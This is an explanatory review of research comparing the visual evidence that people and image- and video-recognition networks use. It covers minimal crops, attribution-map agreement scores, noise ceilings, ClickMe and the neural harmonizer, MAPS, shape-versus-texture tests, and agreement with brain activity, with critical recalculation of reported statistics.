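When people stopped recognizing an action, the crop had removed an average of 24 percent of the handled object's original visible area. The average was 14.4 percent when the model's answer changed from right to wrong and 13.7 percent when the model succeeded, so losing the handled object doesn't explain the model's failures. The surrounding objects lost 9.7 percent of their area when the model's answer became wrong and 5.9 percent when it became right. The researchers infer that the model relies more on context than people do.

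In one video of someone putting something down, a crop kept most of the hand and the object but removed 96 percent of the surrounding objects, and the model's prediction changed from "put" to "close". Another crop kept only 3 percent of the object and less than 1 percent of the hand, but 79 percent of the surroundings, and the prediction was still "put". The surroundings may have supported that prediction, or the model may often predict "put" when there is little evidence. Counting how often it predicts "put" for similar crops of other actions would help distinguish these explanations.

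Another "put" clip shows how hard it is to interpret a single example. Cropping it raised the model's confidence from 0.39 to 0.56. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues first say the crop helped the model focus on the action by removing distracting background. Later they use the same clip as evidence that the model relies on context, because less than 2 percent of the handled object remained.

The evidence about people is stronger. In *Seeing Just Enough*, a statistical analysis of the minimal clips found that people tended to stop recognizing the action when a crop removed the handled object or areas with strong edges. The hand contributed only marginally. This analysis mainly supports the role of the object, whereas the 2026 comparison emphasizes people's reliance on the hand and object together.

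### What follows about the model

As with the 2016 still images, the researchers chose which fragments to compare based on where people failed, so the model could still fail suddenly at other crops despite its small average gap. The human drop is too large to come from this selection alone. With 20 viewers per clip and a true recognition rate of 50 percent for every clip, selection would produce an average gap of about 18 points, roughly half the observed 37.

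The model's low confidence is a separate problem. Its gap was under half a point for "hang", "insert", "peel", "pour" and "serve". It probably recognized neither version of these clips, though it may have recognized both equally well. "Insert", "peel" and "serve" occur only among the hard clips, and in the 2025 results most of the gaps on hard clips were close to zero. The larger drops for "take" and "turn-on" show that the model's confidence can fall at people's boundaries when it starts high enough. For "turn-on", scrambling even caused a larger drop for the model than for people.

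Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues also report the average size of the drops at each level of cropping, using every pair of clips in which recognition fell. These averages cover more than the minimal clips, and people's drops were still larger than the model's. But leaving out the pairs in which recognition rose makes random variation look like a drop. If two groups of 20 viewers had the same true recognition rate of 50 percent, the cases in which the second group did worse would show an average drop of about 14 points. The model's figures contain no such variation, and its low starting confidence limits its drops here too.

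The study does support the narrower claim that Side4Video's confidence does not reliably change much at the boundary where people stop recognizing an action. The results for individual crops also show that the model can give the right verb when almost none of the handled object is visible. They don't establish that it declines gradually in general, or that other video models behave the same way. Side4Video's fixed encoder came from a model of still images, so Side4Video may be less sensitive to the order of events than a network trained on video throughout.

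Running the cropping search on the model's answers would show whether it has sharp boundaries elsewhere. Researchers could then show those clips to people and compare the share that people and the model still recognize. The search would need to start with videos that the model recognizes confidently, so that its recognition can drop.

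## Scoring how far human and network evidence agree

The searches for minimal images compare observers by where their recognition fails. Researchers can also identify the evidence two observers use in the same picture and score how well it matches. There are several such scores, and they can rank the same networks in different orders.

### Comparing maps and exchanging evidence

The simplest score is the correlation between two maps of the same picture, such as a Bubbles map from people and an attribution map from a network. The maps usually have different scales, so researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each pixel's value with its rank before comparing them. The score is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the maps are unrelated.

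A rank correlation gives the order of thousands of background pixels as much weight as the order of the few that matter. It also depends on how smooth the maps are. Human maps are usually smooth, while network maps are often speckled. If random speckle makes up three quarters of the variance in a network's map, the map's correlation with a human map is half what it would be without the speckle. Averaging the network's map over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels would remove most of the speckle and could raise a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.57 without any change to the network.

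To measure overlap instead, the experimenter keeps, say, the top 10 percent of pixels in each map and divides the area the two selections share by the total area they cover. The figure of less than 6 percent for people's and a network's minimal images is such a score. Two unrelated selections share 1 percent of the picture and together cover 19 percent, so they score about 5 percent by chance. The chance score is higher when both selections fall near the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put the object. If both fall at random within the central third, they score about 18 percent. The experimenter can estimate this effect by comparing the human map of one photograph with the network's map of another.

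Both scores are only as reliable as the maps. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), a paper on networks that process language, points out that matching human annotations shows only that an attribution map is plausible to people, not that it is faithful to the network. An attribution method that traced the outline of the main object would agree well with people's maps, even for a network that recognized eagles by the sky.

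A third option is to test people and the network on each other's evidence. People are shown only the pixels that mattered most to the network, the network is given only the regions that people use, and the experimenter records how often each is right. Carter and colleagues did the first half of this when they showed people the 5 percent of pixels that a network needed.

An exchange can give a very different answer from a comparison of maps, because it tests which evidence each observer can use, while accurate maps show which evidence each does use. Suppose a person recognizes an eagle by its head and a network recognizes it by its talons, but either could also recognize it by the other part. Both would pass the exchange, even though their maps don't overlap at all.

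### The noise ceiling

People's maps contain noise, so even a perfect model of human vision would not match them exactly. The noise ceiling is the best agreement a model could reach with human data, given how much people agree with one another. To estimate it, researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, make an average map from each half, and correlate the two maps.

Suppose a network's map correlates at 0.4 with the average human map. If the maps from two halves of the human participants correlate at only 0.45, the network's map matches people's nearly as well as the two halves match each other. If the halves correlate at 0.9, the network's map falls far short of human agreement.

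Dividing 0.4 by the correlation between the halves gives 0.89 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. These numbers compare the network with a second group of people, but they aren't shares of the best possible score. The average over all participants is less noisy than the average over half of them, and a perfect model would have no noise of its own. If r is the correlation between the halves, the reliability of the full average is:

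R = 2r / (1 + r)

R is the share of the variance in the full average that isn't noise. A network whose map equalled the noise-free human map would correlate with the measured map at √R, the noise ceiling. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

| Correlation between halves | Noise ceiling, √R | 0.4 divided by the correlation between halves | 0.4 divided by the noise ceiling |
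|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

A network that correlates at 0.4 with noisy human maps is only about halfway to the noise ceiling, even though it matches those maps nearly as well as a second group of people does.

The ceiling also treats every difference between people as noise. If half of a large group uses the beak and the other half uses the talons, splitting the group at random will give two average maps that each contain both features. These maps will agree closely, even though many pairs of people use entirely different evidence. A network that used only the beak would perfectly match the people who use the beak but still fall well below the ceiling.

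### ClickMe and the trade-off with accuracy

Bubbles takes too many trials to map the evidence people use in hundreds of thousands of photographs. Linsley and colleagues collected maps on that scale with ClickMe, an online game they introduced in 2019. A player sees a photograph and selects the parts that seem most important for recognizing the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The resulting map shows how likely players were to click each pixel.

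ClickMe replaced the human partner in the earlier version, Clicktionary, with the network VGG16. It produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs, compared with 200 for Clicktionary.

These maps record what players believe is important, so they share some of the weaknesses of asking people directly. The partner partly checks those beliefs, because a useless selection won't help the partner name the object. But a ClickMe player who learns from the partner's successes may start choosing parts that help VGG16 more than they help people.

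Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used both sets of maps to score 84 networks. For each network they calculated a gradient map, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. They chose this method because it works on every network without settings to adjust. For each photograph, they calculated the rank correlation between the network's map and the ClickMe map. They averaged these correlations over photographs and divided the result by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from random halves of the players.

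DenseNet121 agreed most with people, scoring 38 percent. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy on ImageNet rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8 percent, but scored 22 percent. BagNet-33, which can't combine evidence across more than a small patch, also scored 22 percent, with an accuracy of 63 percent. People's maps concentrated on parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, and the networks' maps included more of the background.

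Fel and colleagues divided by the correlation between halves, so by the formula above, a perfect network could score about 135 percent. DenseNet121's raw correlation was about 0.25, or 28 percent of the noise ceiling. Dividing by the noise ceiling instead lowers every network's score by the same proportion, so the trade-off remains.

As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps of many photographs into one map, which was brightest near the middle, and used it to predict people's map of each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this average map, even though it was the same for every photograph.

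The same trade-off appeared with the Clicktionary maps, so ClickMe's use of a network as the partner can't fully explain it. The gradient maps could also be responsible. If newer designs have more speckled gradients, they would score lower even when using the same evidence as older networks. Recomputing the scores with smoothed maps, or with maps made by covering parts of the picture, would test this.

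Fel and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Networks may have become better than people at the task, and so less like them. Or networks may rely increasingly on accidental regularities in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that tend to go with certain labels. Fel and colleagues consider these explanations equally likely, partly because many of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which makes very high accuracy hard to interpret.

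### Training networks on human maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to agree with people. A classifier normally learns by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when it gives the wrong labels. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for disagreeing with the ClickMe map:

loss = λ₁ × (difference between maps) + (classification error) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

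The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the added terms count. The last term is a common way to keep a network's weights small. To calculate the difference between the maps, the program:

1. Makes a series of smaller and blurrier copies of the network's gradient map and of the human map.
2. Rescales each copy to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Sets all negative values to 0, so that only the more important regions count.
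4. Measures the difference between the two maps at each level of blur and adds up the results.

Comparing blurred copies gives a network some credit for finding the right part of the picture even when the exact pixels differ. ClickMe covers only some of the training photographs, so the program uses only the classification error for the rest.

The vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to combine, improved the most. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4 percent. Agreement also increased for VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0, though EfficientNetB0 gained little accuracy.

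The rise in agreement is partly circular, because the harmonizer trains a network on the same kind of score that Fel and colleagues then use to evaluate it, although they test it on different photographs. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so a network could learn human-like gradients and still depend on the background when larger parts of the picture are removed. Covering the regions that people and the network use, one at a time, would show whether the harmonized network depends on different evidence.

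In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues asked 199 people to decide whether partly covered photographs contained an animal. Each person saw between 1 and 100 percent of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important, on a scrambled background, and had 550 milliseconds to answer. The researchers gave the same pictures to the networks and compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible. They rescaled the accuracy curves first, because people in a hurry make mistakes even on complete pictures.

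The harmonized ViT's curve was closer to people's than the ordinary ViT's was, although the training had not used these curves. This result is better evidence than the map scores, but the two tests are still related, because the training made the network sensitive to the regions that ClickMe players chose and the experiment showed it the regions that Clicktionary players chose.

The two tests ranked BagNet-33 very differently. Its curve was among those most like people's, and the closest of any network without harmonizer training, but its map agreed with people's ClickMe maps no better than ConvNeXt's did. Among the networks without harmonizer training, DenseNet121 agreed best with the ClickMe maps.

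### MAPS: testing people on a network's evidence

The choice of attribution method also affects the comparison. Muzellec and colleagues used 12 methods to calculate maps for 11 networks. They found that maps from two methods applied to the same network differed more than maps from one method applied to two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. They developed MAPS (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies) to choose between methods by testing observers on the evidence that each method selects.

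MAPS turns an attribution map into a picture that an observer can try to recognize. It keeps the pixels with the strongest influence, whether for or against the label, and replaces the rest with grey. The experimenter sets the share of pixels to keep, from 1 to 50 percent.

The task is to recognize one of ten types of object, such as a bear, a car or a chair. The observer sees a photograph for a tenth of a second, then a grey screen for another tenth of a second, and then chooses between the correct object and one of the other nine, so a guess is right half the time. Averaging over the nine alternatives gives an accuracy for each photograph.

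MAPS scores overall accuracy on the masked photographs and image-level consistency, which here is the correlation across photographs between accuracy on the masked versions and accuracy on the complete ones. If a mask keeps the evidence that people normally use, photographs that are hard when complete should also be hard when masked.

Muzellec and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of networks, where they could compare the attribution maps directly. They paired each network with the one whose accuracy across photographs was most similar to its own. ResNet-50's closest match, for example, was VGG19. They then ranked the 12 attribution methods twice, first by how similar the two networks' maps were and then by how similarly the networks performed on the masked pictures. For ResNet-50, the two rankings correlated at 0.70.

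This correlation is somewhat inflated, because the figure reported for each network is the best result over all the shares of pixels tried. If the two rankings were unrelated, a rank correlation across 12 methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.30, and the best of 12 independent tries would average about 0.49. Each larger set of pixels contains the smaller ones, so the tries are not independent and the true inflation is probably less.

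The best method on average was Noise Tunnel Saliency, which averages the gradient maps of many randomly noised copies of a picture. The worst was Deconvolution, which traces a network's response back through its layers to the pixels. The gap was small. The average correlation between the performance of paired networks was 0.73 for Noise Tunnel Saliency and 0.66 for Deconvolution.

#### How people did

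Muzellec and colleagues chose ConvNeXt for the human experiment because its accuracy across complete photographs was most like people's. They used it to select pixels in 40 photographs and showed the selected pixels to 56 people. With 5 percent of the pixels visible, people were right 84 percent of the time. Allowing for correct guesses, they must have recognized the object on about 68 percent of trials.

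People did far worse in Carter and colleagues' experiment, recognizing only about 10 percent of the pictures from 5 percent of the pixels, with the same allowance for guesses. But those pictures were so small that 5 percent was only about 51 pixels. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, it is about 2,500, enough to trace much of an outline. Carter and colleagues' search also favoured evidence peculiar to one network. The difference between 10 and 68 percent therefore doesn't show that ConvNeXt is closer to human vision than the earlier networks were.

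For comparison, Muzellec and colleagues also tested people on the regions identified by a Bubbles experiment and on the whole object, cut out of its background by hand. The Bubbles experiment used about 36,000 trials to map the same 40 photographs. The paper gives the number of bubbled pictures as 2,000 in one place and about 10,000 in another, so each picture received either about 18 answers or fewer than four.

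People were right on 93 percent of trials with the cut-out objects, but image-level consistency was 0.38, compared with 0.56 for the Bubbles regions. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the presence of the object does not explain people's performance on complete photographs. Removing a busy background makes a hard-to-find animal easy to find, which changes the order of difficulty among the images.

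The difference between 0.38 and 0.56 is uncertain because, with only 40 photographs, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. They run from about 0.08 to 0.62 for 0.38 and from about 0.30 to 0.74 for 0.56. Noise in people's answers explains little of the gap, since the reliability of every set of answers was above 0.8. The noise ceiling is therefore also above 0.8, and correcting for noise would raise 0.38 to at most 0.48.

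Consistency for the pixels that ConvNeXt selected was at least 0.40 at every pixel share, which Muzellec and colleagues describe as high. That minimum is only 0.02 above the 0.38 that they treat as a failure for the cut-out objects, though consistency was higher at other pixel shares.

#### The claim to match Bubbles

Muzellec and colleagues' main practical claim is that MAPS can replace Bubbles without new human trials. To test it, they gave the masked pictures to ConvNeXt and compared its accuracy on each one with people's accuracy on the complete photograph. They then checked whether this agreement was as good as the agreement between people's answers on Bubbles regions and on complete photographs.

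The table lists their t-tests, each comparing results at six levels of visibility. The last column gives the p-value calculated from the reported t.

| Comparison | t, with 5 degrees of freedom | Reported p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's consistency: ConvNeXt's pixels against Bubbles regions | 1.746 | 0.07 | 0.07 (one-sided) |
| Agreement with people: ConvNeXt on its own pixels against people on Bubbles regions | 0.432 | 0.684 | 0.68 (two-sided) |
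| Agreement with people: best attribution method against worst | 1.888 | 0.009 | 0.06 (one-sided) or 0.12 (two-sided) |
| Agreement with monkeys: best method against worst | 2.79 | 0.019 | 0.02 (one-sided) |
| Prediction of monkeys' nerve cells: best method against worst | 2.91 | 0.017 | 0.02 (one-sided) |

The claim that MAPS matches Bubbles rests on the p-value of 0.684, which means only that the test did not detect a difference. With six pairs of results, the test would miss a difference smaller than about 1 standard deviation more than half the time. To show that the methods are equally good, the researchers would need to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the true difference is smaller. They would also need more photographs, because all six levels of visibility use the same 40.

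Another problem is that the researchers chose ConvNeXt because the same complete photographs were hard for it and for people. That alone may make it agree with people on masked photographs, even if the mask keeps the wrong regions. Comparing the best attribution method with the worst on the same network is the right check, since only the mask differs, but the t and p reported for that comparison don't match. A t of 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom gives a one-sided p of 0.059, so the reported 0.009 may be a misprint. If the t is correct, the best method's advantage was not significant at the 5 percent level.

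These figures come from the first version of the preprint, dated 14 October 2025. A second version followed the next day, and Muzellec and colleagues' project page lists the paper as under revision at *Communications Psychology*.

The monkey experiment provides only indirect evidence about which pixels the animals use. Two macaques did the same task with complete photographs, and the researchers compared their accuracy with a network's accuracy on masked ones. The closest network, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, agreed with the monkeys better when Noise Tunnel Saliency had chosen the pixels than when Deconvolution had. The researchers found the same difference when they used the network to predict activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. But the monkeys never saw the masked photographs, so the experiment can't show that those pixels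 were enough for them.

### Whether the trade-off holds for newer networks

The two large comparisons seem to disagree about ConvNeXt. Fel and colleagues found that it was the most accurate network but among those that agreed little with people, while Muzellec and colleagues found that it was the most human-like of 11 networks. Across those 11, accuracy correlated at 0.90 with image-level consistency between the network and people, so more accurate networks tended to be more human-like.

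Both results can be true because Fel and colleagues measured whether the network's output was most sensitive to the pixels that people click, while Muzellec and colleagues measured whether the network had trouble with the same photographs as people. A half-hidden bear in a dark photograph is hard for almost any observer to recognize, whichever parts of the image they use. The two studies may also have used different versions of ConvNeXt, and Muzellec and colleagues retrained the last layer of theirs for their ten objects.

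No published study appears to have repeated the ClickMe comparison on vision models from 2025 or 2026. *Sparks of Explainability* restates the trade-off as a general result, but its evidence comes from the original three datasets. It is therefore unclear whether more accurate models still produce maps that agree less with human maps.

Studies of brain activity have found a similar trade-off. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment*, a 2025 preprint, describes earlier reports that networks that recognize objects more accurately can be worse at predicting neural responses. It investigates whether brain recordings mainly reflect how the brain separates objects from their backgrounds, which a network might do less of as it gets better at naming objects. If so, the decline would be due to both what the recordings measure and how the networks have changed.

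Accuracy is also a poor guide to what networks have in common. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) reduced 162 models' judgements of object similarity to a small number of dimensions. Some dimensions appeared in many models, and models with more of these shared dimensions better predicted people's similarity judgements and the activity of macaque nerve cells. Differences in accuracy, size, design and training data did not explain which dimensions the models shared.

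These results are evidence against a simple rule that networks become less human-like as they improve. They don't establish whether newer networks use the same parts of an image as people do, because a network could treat a horse and a zebra as similar for human-like reasons and still use the grass to recognize either one.

Researchers can also train a network towards human judgements. The Max Planck Institute's *When AI "thinks" like us* describes work published in *Nature* that brought vision models' representations closer to people's. Like the harmonizer, this work shows that training can reduce neural networks' disagreement with people.

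### The same region with different features

Even a perfect match between two maps shows only that the observers use evidence from the same place. If both maps highlight the body of a cat, the person may be using its outline and the network its fur. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to keep the region visible and change one feature inside it.

In an invented example, both observers recognize a cat 95 percent of the time and both depend entirely on its body:

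| Change to the cat's body | Person's accuracy | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cover the body | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Keep the outline, remove the fur pattern | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Keep the fur pattern, break up the outline | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Two observers may use the same region of an image but different features within it. Covering regions would then make them appear to agree perfectly. Showing each observer the other's evidence wouldn't expose the difference either, because both would receive the same piece of the picture. Changing the features would reveal that the observers have almost nothing in common.

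In a large 2026 experiment, Biyu He of New York University and colleagues made changes of this kind and tested people and more than 200 networks. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) reports on the study, which appeared in the journal *iScience*. According to cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a news agency report, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or many small copies of an object that filled the picture and removed the overall outline.

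No network reproduced people's pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. The researchers also filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognized them easily, but most of the networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail" for cats and butterflies. Networks trained on both pictures and text were generally more like people, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

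In the pictures filled with crosses, a network's attribution map could highlight exactly the area of the cat, as a person's would, even though the network was responding to the crosses and the person to the boundary around them. This test is also more informative than accuracy alone, because the wrong answers show which feature the network used.

To study whether people and networks rely on shape or texture, researchers have often made the two conflict. In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed both groups hybrid pictures, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat" and the networks mostly answered "elephant", which led many researchers to conclude that networks rely on texture.

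Burgert, Stoll and colleagues challenged this conclusion at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They argued that a forced choice between two features doesn't measure how much a network depends on either, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work. For example, a network that could recognize 80 percent of objects from shape alone and 85 percent from texture alone might classify nearly every hybrid picture by texture, yet lose little accuracy if the texture disappeared.

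Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one feature at a time, either shape, texture or colour, and measured how far accuracy fell. This is the necessity test from the masking experiments, applied to a feature of the whole picture instead of a region. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, meaning small pieces of contour such as the curve of an ear. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture. How much a network relied on local shape also varied with its design and training.

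As with masked pictures, some of the lost accuracy could come from how unfamiliar a picture looks once its texture is smoothed away. But the finding that networks depend on local shape is consistent with the finding that they do badly with silhouettes. A network that recognizes an ear by its curve will have little to use when small crosses fill the picture and only the overall outline shows what the animal is.

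*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) raises another objection to the hybrid pictures. A network's shape score rises if the network gets better at using shape, but also if it gets worse at using texture. The paper's alternative test uses pairs of pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant, made from the same 16 square patches in different arrangements. An observer who considers only which patches are present must give both pictures the same answer, so recognizing both requires some sensitivity to how the patches fit together. The test works for both people and networks.

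Results for face recognition networks can also depend on the feature and the task. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues with computer-generated faces, large changes in shape did not change a network's answer, but changes in surface texture often did. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, also used faces from an adjustable three-dimensional model, but found that shape mattered more than texture in a network's similarity judgments. They describe the earlier evidence on sensitivity to face shape as mixed. A network may depend on texture to name the faces it has learned and on shape to compare faces, so neither experiment supports a general claim about face networks.

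#### Agreement with the brain through texture

A network that agrees with a person's brain activity may still use different features from the person. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022), Jagadeesh and Gardner compared photographs of objects with scrambled versions that contained similar features in different places. The regions of the visual cortex that respond to particular categories of object distinguished the categories, but did not distinguish the photographs from the scrambled versions. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to the rearrangement, although people notice it easily.

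A network could therefore predict activity in these regions well and still fail to detect that a cat's ear is below its chin. The person would notice, presumably by using information that these regions don't represent in the same way. Comparing the network with the person's answers would reveal this difference, but comparing it with activity in these regions would miss it.

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) extends this explanation, as its title indicates, to how well networks predict brain responses more generally. Many researchers have taken that success as evidence that networks and people recognize objects in the same way. If the shared part is mostly texture, that would also help explain why networks that recognize objects better don't reliably predict brain responses better.

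Observers that use texture may represent it differently. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined a standard network-based description of texture, which records how strongly the responses of different filters vary together across a picture. They report a mismatch between how well networks match the visual system and how closely their texture descriptions match human perception. de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, found that vision transformers predict people's recognition of textures better than a convolutional network does. Two networks could therefore both depend on a cat's fur, but only one might confuse it with the same materials a person would.
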